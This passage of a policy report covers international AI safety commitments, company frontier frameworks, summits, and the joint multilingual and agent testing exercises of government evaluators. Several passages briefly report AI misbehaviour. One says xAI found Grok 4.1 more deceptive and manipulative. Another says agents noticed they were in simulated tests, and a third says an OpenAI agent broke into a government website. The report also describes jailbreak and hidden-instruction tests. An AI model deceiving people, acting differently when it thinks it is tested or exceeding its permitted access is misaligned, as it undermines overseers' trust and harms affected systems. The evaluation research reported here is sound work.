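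Most thresholds are too vague for an outsider to check. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm) without specifying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a rare exception. It applies if the company can make a generational advance, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI and xAI also put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. xAI's figure for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

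Companies are even vaguer about safeguards. None of the 12 set a numerical standard, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a model's refusals. This gap is serious because the Seoul promise to stop depends on whether safeguards are good enough.

The shared thresholds that governments promised at Seoul could have fixed some of this, but in July 2026 companies' thresholds still varied widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that these thresholds differ even in the kinds of risk they cover, and that outsiders often cannot compare or audit them. Two companies can therefore release similar models under very different conditions and both claim to have kept the same promise.

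Thresholds sometimes affect what companies do. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that further testing might show they had crossed a threshold, according to Bengio and colleagues. Even a loosely worded threshold gives staff a reason to test for a particular danger and lets outsiders ask whether a model has crossed it.

### The promise to stop

Few companies clearly repeated the Seoul promise to halt development. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development, and eight of the 12 scored 25% or less. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest capability level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta committed to stopping if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment might not cover a model no more dangerous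 than a rival's. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

Several companies have since weakened their promises. Anthropic's 2025 framework already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. According to the Future of Life Institute, the February 2026 version replaces a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The institute also finds that Google DeepMind has in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and that OpenAI and Meta have weakened theirs.

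A reasonable argument for these changes is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. An expert on the institute's grading panel replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company makes its safeguards depend on its competitors, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

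The Seoul commitments partly addressed this problem, because 16 competitors made the same promise on the same day, with no exception based on what the others might do. A framework that makes stopping depend on what competitors do is hard to reconcile with that text. The companies can cite the clause that lets them revise their approach if they explain why, but that clause covers how they meet the commitments, and reading it as permission to drop one would be a stretch.

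### A disputed case: xAI and Grok 4

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how difficult it is to prove that a company has broken the commitments. xAI had published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds and committed to sharing its evaluation results. It then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results, and did not publish one until 20 August, about six weeks later. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's scores on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft. xAI's final framework, published in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, omitted those thresholds.

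The late model card is the simpler of the two possible breaches. Under the Seoul commitments, companies must be open about how they carry out their risk assessments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Neither exception seems to explain the delay, since xAI eventually published a card. But the commitments set no deadline for reporting on each model, so xAI could argue that a late card was enough.

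The thresholds are more open to argument. xAI could fairly reply that a draft was never binding and that a high score on a cyber test does not prove an intolerable risk, since safeguards might reduce it. But the text also requires companies to explain changes of approach, and removing a threshold just after a model has exceeded it needs a good explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often revise their frameworks without listing the changes or giving reasons for them, so readers cannot easily tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework.

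The summits had no body to hear a complaint or ask xAI for its reasons. In the model card for its next version, Grok 4.1, the company reported that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking such results to release decisions.

Lawmakers have started to give the Seoul promises some legal force. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Illinois will require outside audits every year, starting in 2028. These laws may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because specific commitments are easier to violate.

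### What companies disclose about government testing

The Future of Life Institute also recorded who had tested each company's leading model before release, using company documents and survey answers. Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed the Seoul commitments, and two of the seven named a government tester. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and both AISI and CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google and Meta listed only private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. xAI did not specify any outside testing of Grok 4.1, and Z.ai had commissioned none. The institute found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral's model. Governments may have run tests that the companies did not disclose.

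Even the companies that work with governments make few firm promises about that work. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic committed to notifying a public authority when a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability and poses a material risk to public safety. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read guarantees that outside evaluators can publish their findings without company interference. The Seoul commitments do not require such a guarantee, so a company can meet them and still control what the public learns from an outside test.

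### Paris and New Delhi

The third meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France widened the agenda to include jobs, investment, the environment and access to AI, and the closing statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries with the best-known government evaluators, did not. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

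India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift in focus there from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). They include skills, scientific discovery, economic growth and wider access to AI resources, and one theme covers both trustworthiness and energy efficiency.

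This time the United States and the United Kingdom both signed the declaration, as did China and the rest of the G7. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on the closing day, and others signed later. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, which probably explains much of why so many countries signed. There were three times as many as at Bletchley, but they agreed to less on frontier risks.

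In New Delhi, leading global developers and Indian companies also endorsed two voluntary undertakings, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). One is to share data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. The other is to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings, which could reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi or Swahili. Neither undertaking covers thresholds, government access before release or the frameworks still outstanding from Seoul.

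The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it in 2028. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the Geneva summit, and the Swiss government plans to spend almost 6 million francs on it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland has set two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The second could include a return to the Seoul commitments, but Switzerland has not announced a review of them.

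## The international network of government evaluators and its joint tests

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the same day companies signed their safety commitments, a group of governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The statement led to the creation of the Network six months later. Its members have since carried out three joint testing exercises, in which evaluators from several countries run the same tests on the same models and compare results. The exercises showed that competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model, sometimes because of a single translated word, but they revealed little about which models are dangerous.

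### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States was its first chair. Members planned to work on the risks of AI-generated content, testing general-purpose models, and risk assessments for advanced AI, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Swift reported in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* (2024) that a main theme was the need for common testing methods for the most powerful systems, to avoid a "patchwork" of national rules.

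Five of the ten members are G7 countries: Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union is also a member, and Germany and Italy take part only through it. The other four are Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member, so the Network includes the home governments of the leading American and European developers but not that of the Chinese ones.

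In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". They can agree on methods, run tests together and publish guidance. The Network cannot demand a model from a developer, block a release or tell a member what to do about a result. Membership also does not give a government access to models that another member is testing, because access before release depends on separate agreements between individual governments and companies.

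The table sets out the three exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cyber) |
| Other participants | Advice from other members | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
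| US role | Joint leader | Input and analysis on the cyber tests | Not listed as a participant |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts and 130,800 cyber runs | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 cyber tasks with ten attempts each |

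### November 2024: three teams, one model

American, British and Singaporean evaluators ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was openly available, so they did not need a company's permission. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether a model makes something up. MMMLU compares a model's performance in 14 languages. The teams knew the first two were probably too easy for leading models, but the purpose was to learn how to test together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

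On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The results still differed, with the model scoring 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the United States'.

The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on the length of the model's output. If it is too low, the model runs out of space before it gives an answer. The other was parsing, the step in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. Software that parses too rigidly can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Both problems make the model appear to have made a mistake. After the teams fixed these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, although the model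 had not changed.

On SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately varied their prompts. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that rewards a model for including the correct answer and penalises it for adding anything else. The UK team gave basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent longer refining its instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. All three scores are valid. The UK's is probably closer to what a casual user would see, and the American team's is closer to what the model can do with expert help. A foreign official who received only one score, without the prompt, could not know which of these it measured.

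Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team wrote its reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and native speakers did help in the second exercise.

### February 2025: do safeguards work in other languages?

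The Network released the first results of its second exercise during the Paris summit in February 2025. The full report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The testers started with 699 English prompts. Some asked for help with violent crime, other crimes, copyright violations or invasions of privacy. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Members translated the prompts and had native speakers check the translations, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran the tests on both models. A third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human graders reviewed its grades and overrode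 those they disagreed with.

The two models, which the testers called A and B to hide their identities, gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but no language was more than about 10 to 15% behind. The largest gaps were in resistance to jailbreaks. When Japan ran its own tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

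Some of these scores are hard to interpret because the models often replied in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score is largely a score for English text. Canada's evaluators, who checked the Telugu answers, also marked many as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question, so a model can appear safe in a language because it handles that language poorly.

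Translation could change what a prompt tested. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", a much more innocent request. Differences in national law could also change the test. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user copy T. S. Eliot's work illegally, but the Canadian evaluators judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016. The automated grader was also inconsistent between languages. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends a town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

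The UK led the cyber tests, which used Mistral Large. Its team ran the 40 hacking tasks of a public benchmark, Cybench, ten times each in English and Korean. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. The Network published no scores from these tests. It warned in its summary of both strands, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), that readers should not treat the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

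### July 2025: agents

The third exercise was the largest so far and dealt only with agents. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed account. It does not list the United States among the participants, although the testers used American code to run Cybench.

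Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents and attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. To pass, the agent had to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a fake identity. If the task was harmless but a file contained hidden malicious instructions, the agent had to avoid carrying them out. If the task was harmless but vague, such as sending information to a person who shared a name with another contact, the agent had to finish it safely or ask for clarification. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure.

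Model A passed 46% of the time on average and Model B 23%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to keep safe than chatbots, since scores in the second exercise were far higher. They acknowledge that this comparison is weak because the models and tasks were different. The definition of a pass had also changed. About 30% of the harmless English tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out, and many of those failures count against its safety score. In other cases, incompetence made an agent look safer. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The Canadian evaluators expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

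Two other models graded the agents' work, and native speakers checked it. The automated graders disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, more often than in the second exercise. They were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the graders classified the request as harmless. But for Mandarin, both were stricter than the humans.

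UK evaluators led the cyber tests, which they ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open-weight models, E and F, the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier puzzles from another benchmark, Intercode. Each model had ten attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then varied one setting at a time to see how much each affected the results.

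Success rates depended most on the choice of benchmark. With the ordinary prompt, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode but only 11% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 57% on Intercode and 8% on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. When the testers removed the tool for running Python code, for example, the agents usually ran Python through the command line instead, though they used far more tokens.

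Doubling the token budget to 5 million also made almost no difference. This finding does not apply to today's frontier models, which did much better with larger budgets in AISI's later cyber tests. Seah and colleagues had warned that this might happen with more capable models. A government that had adopted the 2025 budget as a fixed standard would badly underestimate today's models.

Faults in the test environment lowered some scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of that mistake. These tasks were still solvable, so the faults do not explain every failure, but a stronger model might have worked around them more easily.

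The report's statistical analysis found that Model E did worse at a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), while Model F was unaffected, but the list of lessons at the end swaps the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official online summary, repeats the mistake. Governments need to see more than a summary, because one that read only this summary could choose the wrong settings for both models.

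### How the choice of grader changes a score

Japan's part of the second exercise illustrates why one government cannot simply accept another's score. Two models answered the same 400 Japanese prompts about crime, copyright and privacy. An AI model graded every answer, and then human graders reviewed the same answers.

| | Acceptable according to the automated grader | Acceptable according to the human graders |
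|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 359 of 400 (89.8%) | 319 of 400 (79.8%) |
| Model 2 | 389 of 400 (97.3%) | 370 of 400 (92.5%) |

Both graders scored Model 2 higher, so either could be used to rank the two models. But suppose two governments agree that a model is safe enough for public services if at least 85% of its answers are acceptable. The one that relies on the automated grader would approve Model 1 and the one that relies on human graders would reject it, even though the answers and prompts were the same.

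The automated grader also tended to make the more harmful kind of error, accepting answers that humans rejected. The humans found 81 unacceptable answers from Model 1, and the grader caught only 41 of them. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted. The most common problem across the languages was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, one user had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human graders thought it encouraged the test.

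The error in the automated scores varied by model and language, so the governments could not correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The grader overrated Model 1 by ten percentage points but Model 2 by less than five, in the same language and on the same prompts. In the third exercise, the automated graders were too strict in Mandarin. A correction would need a new sample of human verdicts for each model and language, and probably for each type of task.

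Human graders are also an imperfect standard. South Korea used four, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. French and English graders reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright controls, because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer useful to a criminal. In Japan, the human graders could see which model had written each answer and what the automated grader had decided. This may have made them more likely to agree with the automated grader, in which case the true gap between human and automated verdicts would be even larger. In the third exercise, the testers kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet.

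The same problem could arise in tests of much more dangerous abilities if governments share results, as they planned to at Bletchley. The three teams in the first exercise needed transcripts to find out why their maths scores differed, so a government that receives another's finding about cyberattacks would ideally see the transcripts as well as the test settings.

### The change of name

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, said in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The ministry also linked the Network's work to public trust, adoption and jobs. The word "safety"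 appears in the press release only in the Network's old name.

The Network's change of name could mean that governments were retreating from safety. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an outside account of the meeting, describes a change of mandate as well as name. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, now CAISI. In May 2026 NIST also removed the word from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a continuing trend. The Network's original plans included risk assessments for advanced AI, but its main documents from 2026 do not explain how to judge risk from a test result.

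A more favourable reading is that members chose work they could all agree on. Although the British and American governments describe the Network's purpose differently, they can agree on how many times to run a test or how to check an automated grader. The United States was not listed as a participant in the July 2025 exercise, but five months later it hosted the San Diego meeting and drew on its own draft guidance in the discussions. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, although no government has given this as a reason.

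The second reading fits the Network's record better, because all three exercises were about methods, and the first two took place before either the US institute or the Network changed its name. The Network had never had a programme of joint tests for catastrophic risks, so the renaming did not end one, but it did make one less likely. With "safety" in its name, the Network could reasonably expect to be asked why it was not testing for the worst dangers. As a measurement network, it can more easily reply that this is not its job.

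### The common guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they start
- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
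- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

Several of these points address problems the exercises had exposed. The three SQuAD scores, for example, would have caused little confusion if each team had first stated whether it wanted to measure the model's best or typical performance. But the points are general enough that almost any evaluator could accept them, and a government could follow all eight without testing for a severe danger.

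The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first detailed guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guidance covers automatically graded tests and is mainly for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. Its most useful part for comparing results is the distinction between producing answers and grading them. The Network recommends that evaluators apply the same grading criteria to every model. They may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

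To avoid inflated scores, the guidance also recommends that testers who keep adjusting a prompt until a model does well on certain questions not report the score on those questions. As a starting point, they should use 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keep the rest for the final test. They should also compare automated verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, which would have revealed the problem in the Japanese test. Finally, they should check early results against published scores for the same model, which might have exposed Singapore's faulty maths setup before the three teams compared results.

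Testers should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and which company hosted it, because the same model can perform differently on different services. The guidance refers to a US document, NIST AI 800-2, for many of the details, so American influence on the Network's methods is considerable, even though the United States was not listed in the latest joint exercise.

The guidance does not cover red-teaming, agent tests, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, tests of what a model tends to do, or the interpretation of results. These omissions are understandable in a first document, but they include most of the methods that governments need to assess severe dangers. A high score on a biology benchmark does not show whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. To find out, a government would need to run a study with people and judge how much extra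 help is too much.

AISI says agents will be a priority for the next guidance. The July 2025 exercise left several practical questions open. Members have no common rule for setting a token budget when scores are still rising, or for deciding whether a broken tool should count as a failure. They also need to decide how to grade an agent that begins a harmful task and then stops to ask a question. In the third exercise, human graders usually failed such an agent, while some automated graders passed it. Another difficulty is that agents sometimes noticed they were in a simulation. One produced false personal data and then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

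Three members have published papers on the wider questions from February. Singapore's institute proposed ways to test whole AI systems, including the software around a model, and recommended measuring how an agent reaches a result as well as the result. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to start with the decision a test will inform, and to run a quick version before a full one.

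Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would still withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, and successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, but it makes results hardest to compare for the most dangerous abilities. Governments could not easily resolve a disagreement over a bioweapons test by sharing questions and transcripts, as the three teams did with school maths. They would need secure channels, which the Network's guidance does not provide.

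### Whether the exercises tested for severe dangers

The exercises mainly tested evaluation methods, and the participants said this was deliberate. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) states that the main focus of the third exercise was "improving testing methods, not ranking models". Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, but the teams tested it on school maths and reading comprehension. None of the published accounts mentions an unreleased model. The crime and fraud tests covered real harms, but not ones that could cause mass casualties, and no exercise covered biological or chemical weapons. Only the hacking tasks came close to the dangers that most concern AISI and CAISI, and the two models in the third exercise failed about nine in ten of their attempts on the harder set.

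Starting with openly available models and public benchmarks made sense because it let ten governments share everything, including mistakes, without a company's consent or security clearances. It was much better to discover the parsing error on school maths problems than in a dispute over whether a model could help build a weapon. But members have only shown that they can resolve differences under these easy conditions, where they can see each other's code and transcripts, and not yet with a secret test of an unreleased model.

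The Network itself has made the clearest use of the results. After the first exercise, the teams agreed on prompts for the cyber tests before they began, which saved time when they compared results. The third exercise used two automated graders because the second had relied on one. Members with less testing experience also contributed. Kenya, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise. Outside government, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, links to the report on the second exercise.

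There is much less evidence that the results affected policy. None of the published accounts describes a government changing a rule, rejecting a product or asking a developer to fix a model because of an exercise. The testers made this unlikely when they chose to hide which model received which score, since an official reading the reports cannot tell whether Mistral Large or Gemma 2 had the weaker safeguards.

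*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations of the AI summits and proposes giving it a larger role by linking its work to the UN's scientific panel on AI. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. The link could give countries without their own evaluator a say in what the Network measures, but it would not give them test results on unreleased models, because the Network has none to share.

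The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise since July 2025. Agents have become far more capable in that time, so another joint test would be valuable, particularly one that used a current frontier model and included the United States. Members could test the model separately, exchange only the reports they would normally send to a foreign partner, and see whether they reached the same conclusion about its risks. They could then share their transcripts to find out what the reports had missed.

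## How Singapore and Australia take part from outside the G7

Singapore helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests, and Australia contributed to the two held in 2025. Neither country belongs to the G7, and because neither has a company that builds a leading frontier model, each needs a foreign developer's consent to test one before release. Singapore has concentrated on testing methods that other countries and companies can use. Australia set up its institute later, but it announced plans to make independent testing compulsory after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026.

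### Singapore's institute and its motives

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, during the Seoul summit, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre had opened in November 2022 to develop "trust technologies", such as ways for businesses to share data safely. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), develops policy, deals with foreign governments and works with the centre on the technical side. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* gives the institute's mandate as leading the country's AI testing and helping to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. The mandate does not mention any power to demand a model from a developer.

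The Digital Trust Centre has a grant of S$50 million over five years from October 2022, according to its *About Us* page. The grant predates the institute and also pays for other research, business trials and specialist training, so only part of it can go to AI safety. Neither organisation's description of itself gives a separate budget or staff count for the institute.

Singapore has practical reasons to fund evaluations. Its official languages include Malay and Tamil, and foreign developers have less reason than Singapore's government to check that safeguards work in those languages. Singaporeans also rely heavily on foreign models. They use Anthropic's Claude nearly six times as much as expected for the country's population, the second-highest rate among 121 countries, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

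Singapore also has a commercial motive. Its Digital Trust Centre wants to strengthen the country's status as a trusted hub for digital business and to "influence global standards". Evaluation methods suit a small state with these aims because they are fairly cheap to develop and do not require access to anything secret. For example, a team can translate a public benchmark into Malay, run it on an openly available model and publish all its findings.

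### Testing tools and assurance pilots

IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, have produced several testing tools. One of them, Moonshot, is open-source software that comes with many public benchmarks, and Singapore used it for the Network's tests of agents. IMDA also maintains a broader testing framework, AI Verify, which it has aligned with NIST's standards so that companies can more easily operate in both Singapore and the United States.

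In 2025 the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI in ten industries, according to IMDA's press release *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (PR Newswire, 2025). That May, IMDA also announced a starter kit for companies that want to test their own AI applications. A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October 2026. It helps companies check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reported that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the second kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

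Most of this work deals with applications rather than frontier models. A bank could use the first kit to test whether its customer-service chatbot reveals account details, but not whether the underlying model could help a criminal break into the bank. AISI and CAISI try to answer questions of the second kind.

### What Singapore has tested and with whose permission

Singapore and its partners chose openly available models for the first two joint exercises, so they did not need a developer's permission. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has also worked with individual countries. It translated local safety benchmarks with Japan, studied how consistently AI graders judge different languages with Canada, and tested whether agents leak data during routine tasks with South Korea. Its summary of this work does not name the models, so it is unclear whether testing any of them required a company's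 permission.

Anthropic joined an evaluation programme run by Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation in 2023, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. It has also worked with Singaporean institutions to red-team its models in the country's four official languages. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said the early work was limited because the models of the time were not capable enough.

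In October 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with Singapore's digital ministry that covers testing and evaluation. But Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, told The Business Times that the memorandum does not give Singapore priority access to frontier models before their commercial release. Singapore may therefore get technical help from Anthropic but still have to wait for new models until customers can use them. Singapore does not appear to have published a test of any frontier model before its release.

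Its other agreements with developers do not fill this gap. A deal with OpenAI in May 2026 is meant to make Singapore a hub for applied AI, and one with Google DeepMind covers scam detection. Under the most relevant agreement, dated 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft will develop evaluation methods and explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get responsible access to frontier models, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*. They expect to publish a white paper on the subject. IMDA has argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but that probably does not entitle it to give Singapore unreleased versions.

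K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said in October 2026 that Singapore and many other countries had also asked companies for "full transparency immediately" after incidents. Sellitto promised to share information "as quickly as we responsibly can", which lets the company decide how long to wait.

Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. This gives the state a reason to hope that its institute does not find serious faults in Claude. There is no evidence that the stake has influenced any test, but publishing methods and results would help address suspicion that it has. The investment did not secure early access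 either.

### The Singapore Consensus and work in ASEAN

On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 researchers, other experts and policy representatives from 11 countries contributed, including people from the United States and China, according to InfoCom's *Η «Συμφωνία της Σιγκαπούρης» θέτει τις βάσεις για κοινή στρατηγική στην ΤΝ* (2025), a Greek trade publication's account. They started from the International AI Safety Report and divided the research they wanted into three areas:

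- assessing risk, including better measurement of harms, secure facilities for independent audits and early detection of dangerous behaviour
- building trustworthy systems, whose behaviour developers can specify in advance, check and explain
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and intervening in real time

These areas are meant to work as successive lines of defence, so monitoring may catch a danger that testing missed. The contributors left law and policy out of the document, but they identified subjects on which competitors could gain by cooperating, such as risk thresholds and ways to verify commitments. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety.

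The Consensus is a list of research priorities. It creates no duties, gives no one access to a model, and falls well short of a shared test. Its main achievement was to bring American and Chinese researchers together on the technical questions, which the Network cannot easily do because China is not a member. Singapore is a convenient host for such a meeting because it has working relations with both countries. It presented the Consensus to ministers at a technology summit the following month.

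The institute runs workshops and red-teaming challenges with partners from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the wider Asia-Pacific. The aim is to teach testing skills and find out how risks differ between languages and settings. IMDA also supports SEA-LION and MERaLiON, two families of language models built for Southeast Asia. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the Network, so these workshops are probably the main way its neighbours learn about the Network's methods. Those neighbours have not appointed Singapore to speak for them, and the institute describes this work as capacity building rather than representation.

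### Australia's institute: a small budget and no legal powers

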